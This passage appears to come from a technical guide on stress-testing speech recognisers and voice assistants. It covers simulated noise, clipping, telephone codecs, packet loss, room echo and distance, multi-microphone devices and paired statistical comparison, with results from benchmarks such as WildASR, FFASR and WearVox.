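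In one of MSI-Bench's tasks, the model needs a fact that someone mentions in the background while others are talking. Xiong and colleagues remixed 96 of these scenes with the background voice at seven different levels, then gave them to three models and three people. When the background voice was 8 dB louder than the foreground, Gemini 3.1 Pro identified the fact 62.5% of the time and the people 98.5%. When it was 8 dB quieter, both identified it about 16% of the time. The model's errors at the louder level therefore show a weakness in the model, while the quieter level was too hard for the people too. Evaluators need human scores at every level to tell these cases apart.

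Other voices can also prompt a model to speak when nobody has addressed it. Xiong and colleagues stopped some English conversations before anyone had asked the assistant for anything. Gemini 3.5 Flash replied anyway in 48% of cases and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 22%. A test that scores only the answers to questions would miss these replies.

### Clipping and reduced bit depth

Clipping happens when a sound is too loud for the microphone or the recording level. The tops of the waves come out flat, which adds harsh frequencies to the voice. To simulate clipping, the evaluator picks a limit and sets every sample beyond it to that limit.

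A fixed clipping limit affects loud voices more than quiet ones. With a limit of 0.1, a voice that peaks at 0.5 loses most of its peaks, while one that peaks at 0.08 is unchanged. In WildASR, Tay and colleagues avoided this by setting the limit separately for each recording, so that it flattened the highest 40% of sample values. They then restored each recording's original average level.

Chen and colleagues lowered the clipping limit in steps. Their "compression" condition reduces bit depth and uses no telephone or music codec, so its name is misleading. At 8 bits, each sample has only 256 possible values, and at 4 bits only 16. Rounding to fewer values adds a rough noise that is worst in quiet passages and rises by about 6 dB with each bit removed.

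The "compression" test in VoiceBench reduces the audio's bit depth. This can represent cheap hardware, but it is a poor substitute for a phone call because it keeps the high frequencies that an ordinary phone line removes. A good score on this test is therefore weak evidence that an assistant will work by phone.

### Telephone codecs and lost packets

A codec turns sound into a compact form for transmission and back again. G.711, the standard codec for landlines, takes 8,000 samples per second, so it can't carry frequencies above 4,000 Hz. Much of the sound of "s" and "f" is higher than that. It stores each sample in 8 bits but spaces the values unevenly. In the North American version, called μ-law, the formula is

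stored level = ln(1 + 255 × sample size) / ln(256)

where 1 is the largest possible sample. A quiet sample of 0.01 has a stored level of 0.23, about 29 steps from zero. With plain 8-bit rounding it would be only one step from zero. G.711 therefore preserves quiet speech far better than plain 8-bit audio does.

GSM, the codec used in early digital mobile phones, compresses speech much further by storing settings for a simple model of the voice. To apply either codec, Tay and colleagues reduced each recording to 8,000 samples per second, ran it through the codec and converted it back to 16,000, which does not restore the frequencies lost in the reduction.

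The table shows the average English WER of the seven recognisers in WildASR, for people in conversation and people reading aloud.

| Condition | Conversation | Read speech |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 19.9% | 4.1% |
| G.711 | 20.5% | 10.4% |
| GSM | 22.9% | 5.2% |
| Clipping | 30.6% | 15.6% |
| Inserted noise gaps | 87.6% | 6.7% |

On read speech, the average WERs for G.711 and clipping don't represent any of the models, because each is raised by one outlier. The average was higher with G.711 than with GSM, although G.711 is the gentler codec, because Qwen2-Audio's WER rose from 5.8% to 48.3%. The average for the other six recognisers rose only from 3.8% to 4.2%. With clipping, Nova 2's WER reached 60.4%. Without Nova 2, the average would have risen from 3.8% to 8.2%.

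English results may not apply to other languages. GSM raised the average error rate on Korean conversation from 19.5% to 47.6%, compared with a rise of three percentage points in English.

Later mobile codecs can also degrade speech badly. *Q-BWE* (2026), which tests software for restoring missing high frequencies, found that G.711 did little harm and the mobile codec AMR-NB caused most of the damage. A company whose customers call from mobile phones should therefore include a mobile codec in its tests, while an app that sends full-quality sound over the internet may need neither G.711 nor a mobile codec.

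Digital calls also lose packets, which often hold 20 milliseconds of sound each. The receiving device can leave the gap silent or fill it, for example by repeating the last packet. *Q-BWE* tried both at loss rates of 3% and 5%. Repeating the packet gave better scores for perceived quality, while silence sometimes gave a closer match to the original waveform. An evaluator should therefore report how the simulation handles gaps as well as how many packets it drops.

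Published loss rates vary widely. *TELEVAL* uses 10% to 50%, while *VocalBench-zh* reports results at 70%, a rate at which few people would stay on a call. At 70%, the same three models kept between 44% and 63% of their clean scores.

The evaluator should also drop packets in bursts, because real connections often lose several packets in a row. If each packet instead has an independent 5% chance of loss, the chance of losing any particular run of five packets is about one in three million. The simulation then almost never removes a whole syllable, which makes the test too easy. Hu and colleagues found that an unstable signal and echo were the two most disruptive environmental conditions in VCB Bench, ahead of outdoor sounds and public announcements.

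### Invented text

In WildASR, Tay and colleagues inserted three or five stretches of steady noise, each 0.2 or 0.4 seconds long, between parts of a recording, so the noise didn't cover any speech. This more than quadrupled the average WER on conversational English but added less than three points on read English.

One possible cause is invented text. Many recognisers choose each word partly from the sound and partly from the words so far. When the sound contains no speech, the recogniser can rely mainly on the earlier words and write a plausible sentence that nobody said. Tay and colleagues give an example from clipped audio in which "ah yeah" became "I'm with breast".

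WER can show that a recogniser added words, but not what kind of words. On Japanese and Korean conversation, noise gaps raised the average error rate to about 140%, which is only possible if the recognisers added text. The English figure of 87.6% could consist entirely of missed and misheard words, although added text seems likely there too. Even a few bad transcripts can account for most of the overall WER. If a recogniser transcribes 100 ten-word recordings correctly except for adding 200 words to one of them, the overall WER is 20%.

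Clip length probably explains part of the gap between conversational and read speech. Based on the durations published for the WildASR recordings, the conversational English clips average about two seconds and the read ones about ten. The inserted noise averages 1.2 seconds, so it makes up about a third of a conversational clip but only a tenth of a read one. Five invented words also raise the WER far more when the speaker said six words than when they said twenty. A fairer comparison would use clips of equal length, or make the noise a fixed share of each clip.

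A transcript can be badly wrong without being an invention. In *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination*, Sayed, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran two recognisers of a different design from Whisper on about 10,000 WildASR recordings of read and accented English. A program flagged transcripts that differed drastically from the correct text, mostly because they shared no run of four words with it. A language model judged one of the 185 flagged transcripts from one recogniser, and eight of the 116 from the other, to be fluent inventions. In one of these, birds that "look like a dinosaur" became a woman's things that "look like a diamond sword". Most of the rest were ordinary mistakes in short sentences. Another transcript repeated the word "further" dozens of times.

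The program also missed some inventions, and Sayed and colleagues did not test the conversational clips, where the noise gaps did the most harm. Even so, a high WER alone does not show that a recogniser invents text. An evaluator should read the worst transcripts and count inventions, repetitions and ordinary mishearings separately.

The equivalent failure in an assistant is a confident answer based on something nobody said. Xiong and colleagues measured how often models reported missing the background fact. GPT Realtime 2.1 reported 42–56% of its misses at every noise level. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported 44% of its misses when the background voice was loudest but only 6% when it was quietest, so it guessed more often when its guesses were less reliable.

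### What simulated noise leaves out

When it is noisy, people talk louder and change their pitch and timing, usually without meaning to. This is called the Lombard effect, and it is missing from synthetic speech that has noise added afterwards. *Mandarin Lombard Flavor Classification* (2023) recorded ten students and found that their speech changed in steps as the noise got louder. The first step came at 45 decibels with steady noise and at 55 with babble, so the effect depends on the type of noise as well as its level.

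Leaving out the Lombard effect, the way people change their speech in noise, probably makes tests in loud noise too hard. *Investigating the Lombard Effect Influence on End-to-End Audio-Visual Speech Recognition* (2019) trained a recogniser on ordinary speech and tested it on new speakers. At signal-to-noise ratios between −15 and −6 dB, it recognised Lombard speech better than ordinary speech. Training and testing on ordinary speech therefore slightly underestimated how well the system would recognise people who were actually talking over noise.

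The opposite can happen with software that handles raised voices badly. *Effects of Lombard Reflex on the Performance of Deep-Learning-Based Audio-Visual Speech Enhancement* (2018) found that training noise-removal software on Lombard speech could improve its performance by as much as 5 dB for speakers in its training data, and by less for new speakers. Both studies used much older systems than today's assistants, so the size of the effect on current models is uncertain.

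Turning up the volume of a TTS voice does not reproduce the way people's voices change in noise. *Deep Speech* (2014), a paper on an early neural speech recogniser, recorded people while playing loud noise through their headphones, so the recordings captured their raised voices without the noise. An evaluator could do the same with a few people and then add noise at any SNR.

Many phones, headsets and calling apps also remove noise before the model receives the sound. If this works well, a test with the full noise is harder than real use. But noise removal can damage the speech. *When De-noising Hurts* (2025) describes earlier research in which aggressive noise reduction harmed recognition more than the original noise did.

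Fela and Mowlaee tested a language model on 2,974 recordings of people giving commands to an assistant. Adding noise at 10 dB changed the model's interpretation of the user's intent in 13.5% of cases, compared with the clean recordings. This rose to 31.8% when a noise-removal program called MetricGAN+ processed the noisy audio, although a standard measure of sound quality improved. For example, "What is the capital of Kazakhstan?" became "This is a caption for Justin." A test with unprocessed noise would therefore underestimate how often the model misinterprets users whose devices run this program.

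MetricGAN+ is only one program, and its developers trained it to raise that same quality score. Fela and Mowlaee got the same ranking of conditions with a second recogniser, but Whisper's WER was already 51% on the clean recordings, so the effect may be larger or smaller on easier speech. The best check is to run the test audio through the noise removal that the product uses.

Real noise changes from moment to moment. Steady noise can make a test too easy, because it never drowns out a phone number the way a passing lorry can, or too hard, because it lacks the quiet moments in which a listener can catch a word. The timing of the loud moments matters as much as their average level. MSI-Bench inserts its sudden sounds between words, which keeps the speech clear but doesn't test what happens when a sound such as a slammed door hides a word the model needs. Mixing each question with several stretches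 of the same noise recording shows how much the score depends on this timing.

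## Simulating echo and distance

Unlike noise, echo consists of the speech itself, arriving late. When someone talks across a kitchen, the microphone picks up the voice directly, then thousands of weaker copies that have bounced off the walls, floor and furniture. An evaluator can add these copies to a clean recording with a room impulse response, which is what a microphone in the room would record from a single click.

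### Placing a voice in a room

The calculation treats each sample of the dry speech (speech without echo) as a click of a certain size. Every click sets off its own copy of the room's response, and adding up the copies gives the speech as the microphone would record it. Engineers call this convolution:

output at time t = sum over all delays d of (response at delay d × dry speech at time t − d)

Suppose the dry speech has only two samples, 1 and 0.5, and the room's response is 1, 0, 0.4, which represents the direct sound and a single echo two samples later, 40% as strong. The first speech sample produces 1, 0, 0.4. The second produces 0.5, 0, 0.2, starting one sample later. Their sum is 1, 0.5, 0.4, 0.2. Real responses are much longer. An echo of 0.6 seconds takes 9,600 values at 16,000 samples per second, but a computer can still process a short question almost instantly.

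Each noise source, such as a dishwasher, needs its own impulse response because it is in a different place from the talker. The evaluator therefore convolves the speech and each noise source separately, then adds the results. The evaluator adds microphone hiss last, without echo, because it arises inside the device. Mixing the speech and noise before convolving them is a mistake, because the noise then seems to come from the talker's mouth.

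The speech also has to be dry, meaning free of echo, before convolution. TTS voices usually are, but a voice cloned from an echoing clip may reproduce some of the echo, and convolution would then add a second room's echo to it.

### Why turning down the volume does not simulate distance

Reverberation time, or RT60, is how long sound in a room takes to fall by 60 dB, to a millionth of its power. A furnished living room might have an RT60 of about half a second, and a large church several seconds. Background noise usually hides the end of the decay, so engineers often time a fall of 20 dB and multiply by three.

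RT60 is roughly the same throughout a room, so it can't show how far away the talker is. For that, the evaluator needs the direct-to-reverberant ratio:

direct-to-reverberant ratio = 10 × log₁₀(energy of the direct sound / energy of the reflections)

The evaluator can calculate the ratio of direct to reflected sound energy from the impulse response by counting the first peak, with a few milliseconds around it, as direct sound and everything later as reflections.

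Each time the distance doubles, the direct sound falls by 6 dB. The reflections come from all sides and have about the same level everywhere in the room. Close to the talker the direct sound is stronger, and far away the reflections are. The distance at which the two are equal is the critical distance. With the volume in cubic metres and RT60 in seconds, it is approximately

critical distance in metres = 0.057 × √(room volume / RT60)

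In a 60 m³ room with an RT60 of 0.6 seconds, the critical distance is 0.057 × √(60 / 0.6), or 0.57 m. At 3 m, the direct sound is weaker than the reflections by 20 × log₁₀(3 / 0.57), or about 14 dB. The formula assumes that the talker radiates sound equally in all directions. People project most of their voice forwards, so the critical distance is somewhat longer when they face the microphone.

Suppose the talker in this room moves from 0.3 m to 3 m from the microphone. The direct sound falls by 20 dB, but the total sound falls by only about 6.5 dB, because the reflections stay the same. The direct-to-reverberant ratio drops from about 6 dB to −14 dB. Turning down the volume of a recording weakens the direct sound and the reflections equally, so the ratio doesn't change. A volume test like the one in VoiceBench therefore can't measure how well an assistant handles distant speech.

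Speech at −14 dB can still be understandable. Reflections that arrive within about 50 milliseconds mostly reinforce the sound for human listeners, while later ones blur into the following syllables. If the echo in the example room dies away evenly, about two-thirds of the reflected energy arrives in those first 50 milliseconds. People can therefore usually follow someone on the other side of a living room, and a model that can't do so has a weakness worth reporting.

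### Measured, mirrored and computed rooms

An evaluator can measure a room's impulse response by playing a known sound, usually a rising tone, through a loudspeaker and calculating the response from the recording. The response includes the effects of everything in the room, such as shelves and curtains, as well as those of the loudspeaker and microphone. It is valid only for the positions of those two devices. Measuring many rooms takes a lot of time, so collections of measured responses cover few rooms.

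The image-source method is the simulation that takes the least computation. It assumes a simple, usually box-shaped room and treats each wall as a mirror with a copy of the talker behind it. Suppose the talker is 3 m from the microphone and both are 1.5 m from a side wall. The mirrored talker is then 4.24 m from the microphone, so its sound arrives 3.6 milliseconds after the direct sound and at 71% of the amplitude, minus whatever the wall absorbs. Mirroring the copies in the other walls gives the later reflections. The method can produce thousands of rooms quickly, but the rooms are empty. Saini, Bezzam and colleagues (2026) point out in *FFASR* that it also leaves out how sound bends around obstacles, scatters off uneven surfaces and resonates in the room at low frequencies.

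Hybrid simulation calculates how sound waves spread through a detailed model of the room, but only at low frequencies, where this matters most and takes the least computing. At high frequencies it uses a simpler geometric method, which treats sound as rays. The simulator that Saini and colleagues used switches methods at 2,000 Hz. Most of the energy of consonants lies above that, so even this simulator uses the simpler method for many of the sounds that distinguish words.

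Seven of the eight FFASR researchers work at Treble Technologies, which makes the simulator and sells acoustic simulation software. The eighth works at Hugging Face, whose website hosts the results. Saini and colleagues cite two studies, also by Treble staff, in which software trained on hybrid responses led to word error rates up to 38% lower on measured test data than software trained on image-source responses. This is evidence that hybrid responses make better training material, but not that stress tests with image-source rooms give the wrong result.

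### Room size and "far-field" in VoiceBench

To test echo in VoiceBench, Chen and colleagues varied the room size in a Microsoft toolkit, treating larger rooms as more reverberant. As with noise, the assistants with Whisper encoders were about equally robust, with the pipeline slightly ahead. VITA did far worse, and its answers often made almost no sense even with mild echo. This may be because its encoder had much less training than Whisper.

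Room size is a poor measure of how hard speech is to understand. If every dimension of a room doubles and the walls keep the same material, the volume grows eightfold, RT60 roughly doubles and, by the formula above, so does the critical distance. At a given distance, the echo lasts longer, but the direct sound is 6 dB stronger relative to it. Whether speech is harder to understand in the larger room depends on where the talker stands. *ICASSP 2024 Speech Signal Improvement Challenge* (2024), which introduced the toolkit as a source of training data for a contest in improving call quality, doesn't explain how the toolkit generates echo. Evaluators who use such a tool should measure and report the RT60 and direct-to-reverberant ratio of its output instead of the setting.

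The 2024 preprint of VoiceBench described its reverberation test in terms of RT60 and also included a "far-field" condition. This condition put clean speech through a low-pass filter, which removes high frequencies, on the grounds that air and reflections weaken them over distance. Over 3 m, however, air absorbs less than half a decibel even at 8,000 Hz. The filter also muffles speech without adding any echo. A good score in this condition is therefore little evidence that a model can understand someone talking across a room. The version published in 2026 no longer includes it.

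### Separating echo from distance in WildASR

Tay and colleagues tested echo and distance separately in WildASR by applying the image-source method to recordings of real people. For echo, they set RT60 to 0.4, 0.8 and 1.6 seconds. For distance, they kept RT60 fixed and put the talker 4, 8 and 16 m from the microphone. The table gives the average error rates of seven recognisers (word errors for English, character errors for the other languages).

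| Speech | Original | Echo | Distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English conversation | 19.9% | 31.9% | 26.0% |
| English read aloud | 4.1% | 9.5% | 15.8% |
| Chinese conversation | 14.6% | 25.7% | 23.1% |
| Chinese read aloud | 7.8% | 13.0% | 12.3% |
| Japanese conversation | 19.7% | 45.3% | 33.7% |
| Japanese read aloud | 5.1% | 15.5% | 13.5% |
| Korean conversation | 19.5% | 46.6% | 40.1% |
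| Korean read aloud | 5.9% | 15.5% | 19.1% |

As with clipping and telephone codecs, one or two recognisers account for much of the increase in errors on read speech. For English speech at a distance, Nova 2 had an error rate of 71.0%, while the other six averaged 6.6%, up from 3.8% on the original recordings. For Korean, Qwen2-Audio reached 57.0% and Nova 2 45.9%, but the other five averaged 6.1%. Most of these recognisers can transcribe read speech from across a large simulated room.

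The echo and distance tests overlap because both change the direct-to-reverberant ratio. Quadrupling RT60 in the same room halves the critical distance, which lowers the ratio at a given spot by 6 dB, so the echo test makes the echo both longer and stronger. The distance test mainly changes the strength of the direct sound, so its results are easier to interpret.

Its distances are too long for most homes, though, and a talker could be 16 m away only in something like a hall. Tay and colleagues don't give the size of their simulated room or its fixed RT60, but an 800 m³ hall with an RT60 of 0.8 seconds would have a critical distance of 1.8 m, less than half the shortest test distance of 4 m. The test therefore skips the first few metres, where reflected sound becomes louder than direct sound and where most people talk to their devices. In the 60 m³ room, distances of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 m would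 cover direct-to-reflected ratios from about +1 to −17 dB.

Average error rates can also hide how unreliable a recogniser has become. Tay and colleagues plotted Qwen2-Audio's errors on read English and Chinese as the echo got stronger. The average rose gradually, but the 90th percentile, the error rate that one recording in ten exceeds, rose faster. They suggest setting the limit of acceptable echo at the point where the 90th percentile turns sharply upwards. A voice agent could ask the user to repeat the question or come closer once the echo passed that limit.

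People who transcribed samples from WildASR had an average error rate of 4.7%, so most of the speech was clear. But Tay and colleagues don't report this figure separately for each condition, so the average doesn't show whether people could still follow a talker at 16 m or with an RT60 of 1.6 seconds.

### How FFASR combines rooms and noise

FFASR, published in September 2026, is a more elaborate test of recognisers. Six women and nine men each read 80 English sentences in an anechoic chamber, a room whose walls absorb almost all sound. Thirteen of the fifteen were not native speakers. One person checked the 1,200 recordings and removed 311 for mistakes or defects, leaving 889.

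Saini and colleagues then simulated 14 furnished rooms, including living rooms, offices, classrooms and restaurants. The average room had a volume of 129 m³ and a reverberation time of 0.60 seconds, and the talker was on average 4 m from the microphone. By the earlier formula, a typical talker's direct sound would be about 14 dB weaker than the reflections, much as in the 60 m³ example.

They produced each test clip in these steps:

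1. Choose a recording and one or two background sounds.
2. Choose a room, and positions for the talker, the noise sources and the microphone.
3. Convolve each sound with the impulse response for its position.
4. Remove frequencies below 70 Hz and add a faint hiss, to imitate a small microphone.
5. Add the sounds together and measure the signal-to-noise ratio while someone is speaking.
6. Put the clip in the low group (−2 to 6 dB), the middle group (8 to 12 dB) or the high group (at least 14 dB), and discard it if it falls between groups.

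They measured the SNR at the end because the room changes it. Suppose a person 3 m from the microphone and an air conditioner 1 m away produce the same sound power. In the open air, the SNR at the microphone would be −9.5 dB. In the 60 m³ room it would be only about −1 dB, because most of the sound from both sources reaches the microphone by reflection. An evaluator who set the SNR before adding the room would label the clip with the wrong SNR.

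This SNR counts the reflected speech as part of the signal. A clip can have very little noise and still be hard to understand because of echo, so the evaluator should report the direct-to-reverberant ratio alongside the SNR.

The table gives results for the 15 leading recognisers of the 24 tested.

| Condition | Clips | Mean WER | Range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Near the microphone | 889 | 4.4% | 3.8–5.4% |
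| Still talker, high SNR | 1,746 | 10.1% | 6.7–15.1% |
| Still talker, middle SNR | 1,938 | 20.5% | 13.9–29.5% |
| Still talker, low SNR | 1,647 | 41.3% | 28.4–57.0% |
| Moving talker, high SNR | 1,808 | 11.5% | 8.2–16.8% |
| Moving talker, middle SNR | 1,816 | 23.2% | 15.3–32.3% |
| Moving talker, low SNR | 1,793 | 43.5% | 30.7–60.0% |
| Real office, measured response | 2,000 | 29.0% | 20.0–45.0% |
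| Same office, simulated response | 2,000 | 27.7% | 18.6–42.6% |

On clean speech, the 15 recognisers were within 1.6 points of one another, but in the low-SNR rooms they were almost 29 points apart. The clean scores are therefore almost no help in choosing a recogniser for a smart speaker. Versions of Whisper compressed to run faster kept up with the others on clean speech but fell furthest behind in loud noise. Two small Whisper models outside the leading 15 had WERs of 117% and 137% at low SNR. They repeated phrases or invented sentences when there was little or no speech.

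FFASR's near-field baseline is cleaner than ordinary use because its recordings include no room acoustics. *Treble10* (2025), which describes an earlier set of the company's simulated responses, uses "near-field" for speech into a phone or headset, where echo and noise are comparatively weak but still present. Some of the rise from 4.4% to 41.3% would therefore appear even if the person were holding the phone.

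It's also unclear how much of the rise comes from echo. Every clip in the furnished rooms also has noise, and the three SNR groups may differ in more than noise. All the talkers start at the same loudness, so those who are far away or in large rooms are more likely to fall into the low-SNR group. Saini and colleagues don't report distances for each group. To separate the effects of echo and noise, an evaluator would test the same talkers in the same positions, once without background noise and once at each noise level.

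The paper's description of the data appears to contain two reporting errors. The text gives the smallest room as 53 m³, but a table of acoustic statistics gives 17 m³. That table also lists an SNR of 88.9 dB, which should be impossible because the added microphone hiss alone would keep the SNR far lower. Both probably have little effect on the averages, but they should be corrected.

Saini and colleagues simulated a moving talker by changing the impulse response continuously along a path through the room. Movement made little difference, adding 1.3 points to the WER at high SNR, 2.7 at middle SNR and 2.2 at low SNR. The researchers had expected the largest increase at low SNR and suggest that the noise there hides the effect of movement. The comparison is inexact because a clip can change SNR groups when the talker moves. Most evaluators will find it more useful to spend time on more rooms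 or noise levels than on moving talkers.

FFASR scores only transcripts. Answer quality can vary widely at the same WER, so a developer who sees WER rise from 4.4% to 41.3% can't work out how many more questions an assistant would get wrong. An evaluator could run spoken questions through the same simulated rooms and score the answers, but not with FFASR's own audio, which Saini and colleagues keep private so that developers can't train on it. For the same reason, they don't test models that run only on a company's servers, such as GPT and Gemini.

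### How far one office supports the simulation

The last two conditions in FFASR check the simulation against a real room. Treble had measured 44 impulse responses in one office, with six microphone positions and three wall treatments: bare brick (RT60 of about 0.9 seconds), furnished (0.6) and fitted with sound-absorbing panels (0.3). Saini and colleagues simulated the same 44 responses and applied both sets to the same speech. The mean WER was 29.0% with the measured responses and 27.7% with the simulated ones.

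This is close agreement, especially compared with the rise of 37 points between clean speech and low SNR. In Saini and colleagues' figures, the measured version was 1.3 points harder on average, with a 95% interval of 0.7 to 1.9 across the recognisers. The simulated office was therefore probably slightly too easy, though the difference is too small to matter for most purposes. They describe the remaining differences as "roughly zero-mean", meaning that neither version was consistently harder, which their figures don't seem to support.

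The gap between simulation and measurement was much larger for some recognisers. Among the leading 15, the measured office ranged from 2.5 points easier than the simulation to 2.8 points harder. Among the weaker ones, it was up to 12.7 points harder. A simulation can therefore be accurate for good models but underestimate how badly a fragile one will do, which matters because finding fragile models is a main purpose of stress tests.

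The 95% interval covers only variation between recognisers, not how much the gap would vary between rooms, because there was only one room. An office is also fairly easy to model when the engineers can measure its walls and know what covers them. A stranger's kitchen, with open shelves, a tiled floor and a doorway into the hall, would be harder. Large effects of echo would probably also appear in such rooms, but results from one office are weak evidence for a particular error rate there.

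The comparison also tests only the impulse responses. In both versions, the researchers convolved speech from the anechoic chamber with an impulse response instead of recording people talking to a device in the office. They also didn't try the image-source method on the same office, so FFASR can't show whether the more compute-intensive hybrid simulation was necessary. An evaluator without hybrid software could run a similar check by measuring a few impulse responses in rooms like those of the intended users, then comparing the scores with those from image-source versions.

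A good match helps Treble sell its software, which is a reason to want an outside check. The test audio is private, so the study is harder to repeat exactly, but another laboratory could measure several rooms of its own and compare them with simulations.

### What a single channel leaves out

FFASR gives each recogniser audio from one simulated microphone, but many smart speakers, laptops and headsets have several microphones and combine their signals before sending them to the model.

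The usual way to combine them is beamforming. A voice reaches the microphones at slightly different times. If two microphones are 10 cm apart, sound from the side reaches the second one 0.29 milliseconds later, which is between four and five samples at 16,000 per second. The device shifts the signals so that the voice lines up and then adds them. The voice gets stronger, while sounds from other directions partly cancel. When the noise at each microphone is independent, the SNR improves by

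gain in dB = 10 × log₁₀(number of microphones)

Combining four microphones can ideally raise the signal-to-noise ratio by 6 dB. That would move an FFASR clip from 4 dB, in the low group, to 10 dB, in the middle group, where the mean WER is half as high. Real gains vary, because beamforming can't remove noise that comes from the same direction as the talker, and it can distort the voice. Even so, a test with one microphone probably underestimates how well a device with several microphones performs.

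Devices also remove the sound of their own loudspeakers from the microphone signal, a process called echo cancellation. The "echo" is the assistant's voice or music returning to the microphone, not the user's voice bouncing off the walls. Cancellation matters most when a user interrupts a spoken answer. A test can reveal echo cancellation failures only if the device plays sound during the test.

Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Meta, avoided these gaps in *WearVox* by recording people with the device itself, a pair of AI glasses with several microphones. The 3,842 recordings include factual questions, commands for software tools, translated conversations and side talk (speech not addressed to the assistant). About 63% of the recordings with location data were made outdoors, in places such as streets, parks and construction sites. Speakers followed their scripts loosely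 to sound natural.

The tested models take single-channel input, so the researchers first combined the channels by beamforming. The table gives the percentage of correct responses. "Overall" also includes factual questions that came with search results.

| System | Questions from memory | Tool commands | Side talk | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 61.4 | 68.1 | 91.4 | 71.3 |
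| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.8 | 44.4 | 88.2 | 59.8 |
| Whisper with GPT-5 | 70.6 | 35.7 | 73.8 | 57.8 |
| Kimi-Audio | 31.5 | 63.0 | 47.0 | 43.6 |
| GPT-4o Audio | 59.4 | 8.9 | 66.0 | 43.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 29.8 | 7.3 | 60.4 | 33.1 |
| Gemma 3n | 20.4 | 5.7 | 59.9 | 29.7 |

The pipeline was best at answering questions but worse than Gemini at ignoring side talk. One likely reason is that a transcript doesn't show whether the words came from the wearer or someone three metres away. Low scores also have causes unrelated to sound. GPT-4o Audio, for example, often answered tool commands directly instead of writing them in the required format.

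Five of the systems did 3–15% worse outdoors, but Kimi-Audio did better there. Gemini with reasoning did about as well in outdoor noise as in quiet rooms, though it took 5.5 seconds on average to start responding, compared with 1.6 seconds without reasoning. Lin and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes models more robust to noise, but one model is weak evidence for that. The indoor and outdoor recordings also contain different requests, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of noise the way a simulation can.

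Lin and colleagues tested what is lost when a device reduces its microphones to one channel. They trained two versions of a model based on Meta's Llama 4 Scout, one that received only the beamformed channel and one that also received the unprocessed signal from one microphone. The two-channel version was better at ignoring side talk (93.9% against 85.4%) and at tool commands (63.9% against 58.5%), and it scored higher overall (66.4% against 61.9%). The two versions did equally well on factual questions. A second channel can help a model work out where a voice comes from, which matters most when the model has to decide whether to respond.

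Both versions used beamforming, so the experiment doesn't measure how much beamforming helps. *3-D Feature and Acoustic Modeling for Far-Field Speech Recognition* (2019) had already tried giving a recogniser the separate channels, when combining them first was still the most successful approach in echoing rooms.

WearVox doesn't test far-field questions either, because the wearer's mouth is always close to the glasses and it is mainly the other people who are at a distance. Its results apply to glasses and perhaps headsets, but they can't replace a test of a smart speaker across a living room.

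Simulations can include several microphones if the evaluator uses a separate impulse response for each one. Lin and colleagues trained their second model on simulated five-channel recordings, and it still did better than the first on real ones. The impulse responses in FFASR contain enough directional information to simulate a set of microphones, which Saini and colleagues plan to do. Copying the device's own processing is harder because manufacturers rarely publish it.

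For a finished product, it's often easier to play the dry test speech through a loudspeaker and record it with the device. Playing a hundred questions from 0.5, 2 and 4 m in three or four rooms takes a few days. The words and voices stay the same as in the simulation, and the recordings include the effects of the microphones, beamforming and any automatic volume control. Playing some of the questions while the device is talking also tests echo cancellation. A loudspeaker spreads sound differently from a human mouth, so the evaluator should choose a small one and point it the way a person would face. It should be set to the loudness of normal speech.

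## Running the conditions, alone and combined, and measuring the drop

Once the audio is ready, the evaluator tests the model on every condition and compares the scores. Chance alone can move a score by several points, so much of the work is distinguishing a real drop from random variation.

### Setting up the runs

Every condition should contain the same questions, even after the evaluator has removed faulty recordings.

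Many alterations involve random choices, such as which stretch of traffic noise to add or where to place the talker in a room. The program makes these choices from a seed, a starting number that always produces the same sequence of choices. With one fixed seed per question, the 10 dB and 0 dB versions contain the same stretch of noise at different levels, and every model gets the same audio. If the seed changed, a car horn might cover the key word in one version and miss it in the other. Saving the finished audio also helps, because a software update can change what a seed produces.

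The model and its instructions also have to stay the same. Companies can update a hosted model without notice, so it's better to alternate between clean and altered questions than to run the clean ones in March and the noisy ones in May. Small changes in the instructions can also greatly affect the error rate. Tay and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to transcribe the same recordings with ten differently worded requests. The standard deviation of the error rates was at most 0.6 points on English speech but 46 points on Chinese child speech, more than most kinds of noise would cause.

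Testing each factor alone first makes sense because a combined test can't show which factor caused the drop. Testing every combination is rarely practical, since five factors at three levels each, counting "absent" as a level, give 3⁵, or 243, combinations. A manageable plan is to run each factor alone at several levels, then a few pairs that are likely to make each other worse, such as noise and echo, and finally one combination that resembles real use. Removing one factor at a time from that last combination shows which one would be most worth fixing.

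### Comparing each question with itself

Suppose a model answers 160 of 199 questions correctly when the speech is clean and 148 when it is noisy. The table shows what happened to the individual questions.

| | Right with noise | Wrong with noise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right when clean | 140 | 20 |
| Wrong when clean | 8 | 31 |

Only the 28 questions whose result changed carry information about the effect of the noise. If the noise had no effect, each of them would be as likely to be a gain as a loss, like the toss of a coin. There are 4,791,323 ways to get eight or fewer heads in 28 tosses, out of 2²⁸ possible sequences. Doubling the probability, to allow for an equally uneven split in the other direction, gives

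p = 2 × 4,791,323 / 268,435,456 = 0.036

A split this uneven would therefore occur by chance about 4% of the time. This calculation is the exact form of McNemar's test.

An evaluator who treated the two scores as coming from different sets of questions would get a p-value of about 0.15 and might dismiss the drop. That calculation includes uncertainty about whether one set was harder than the other, but both scores come from the same questions. Accounting for this pairing reduces the standard error of the drop from 4.2 percentage points to 2.6.

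For answers scored from 1 to 5, a paired permutation test serves the same purpose. The program calculates each question's change in score. It then flips or keeps the sign of each change at random and averages the results, repeating this thousands of times to count how often the average is at least as far from zero as the observed average. If the conditions use different speakers, as with age and accent, the test also has to allow for variation between speakers.

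A long list of conditions will produce some false positives. If 20 harmless conditions each have a 5% chance of appearing harmful, one will do so on average. The Holm correction guards against this by multiplying the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on.

### How much repeated runs help

A model may answer the same recording differently on a second attempt, which probably explains some of the eight questions gained with noise. Running each condition several times and averaging the results for each question reduces this variation. The standard error of the drop is then roughly

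standard error = √((B + W / r) / n)

where B is how much the true effect of the noise varies between questions, W is how much the measured change varies from run to run, r is the number of runs of each condition and n is the number of questions.

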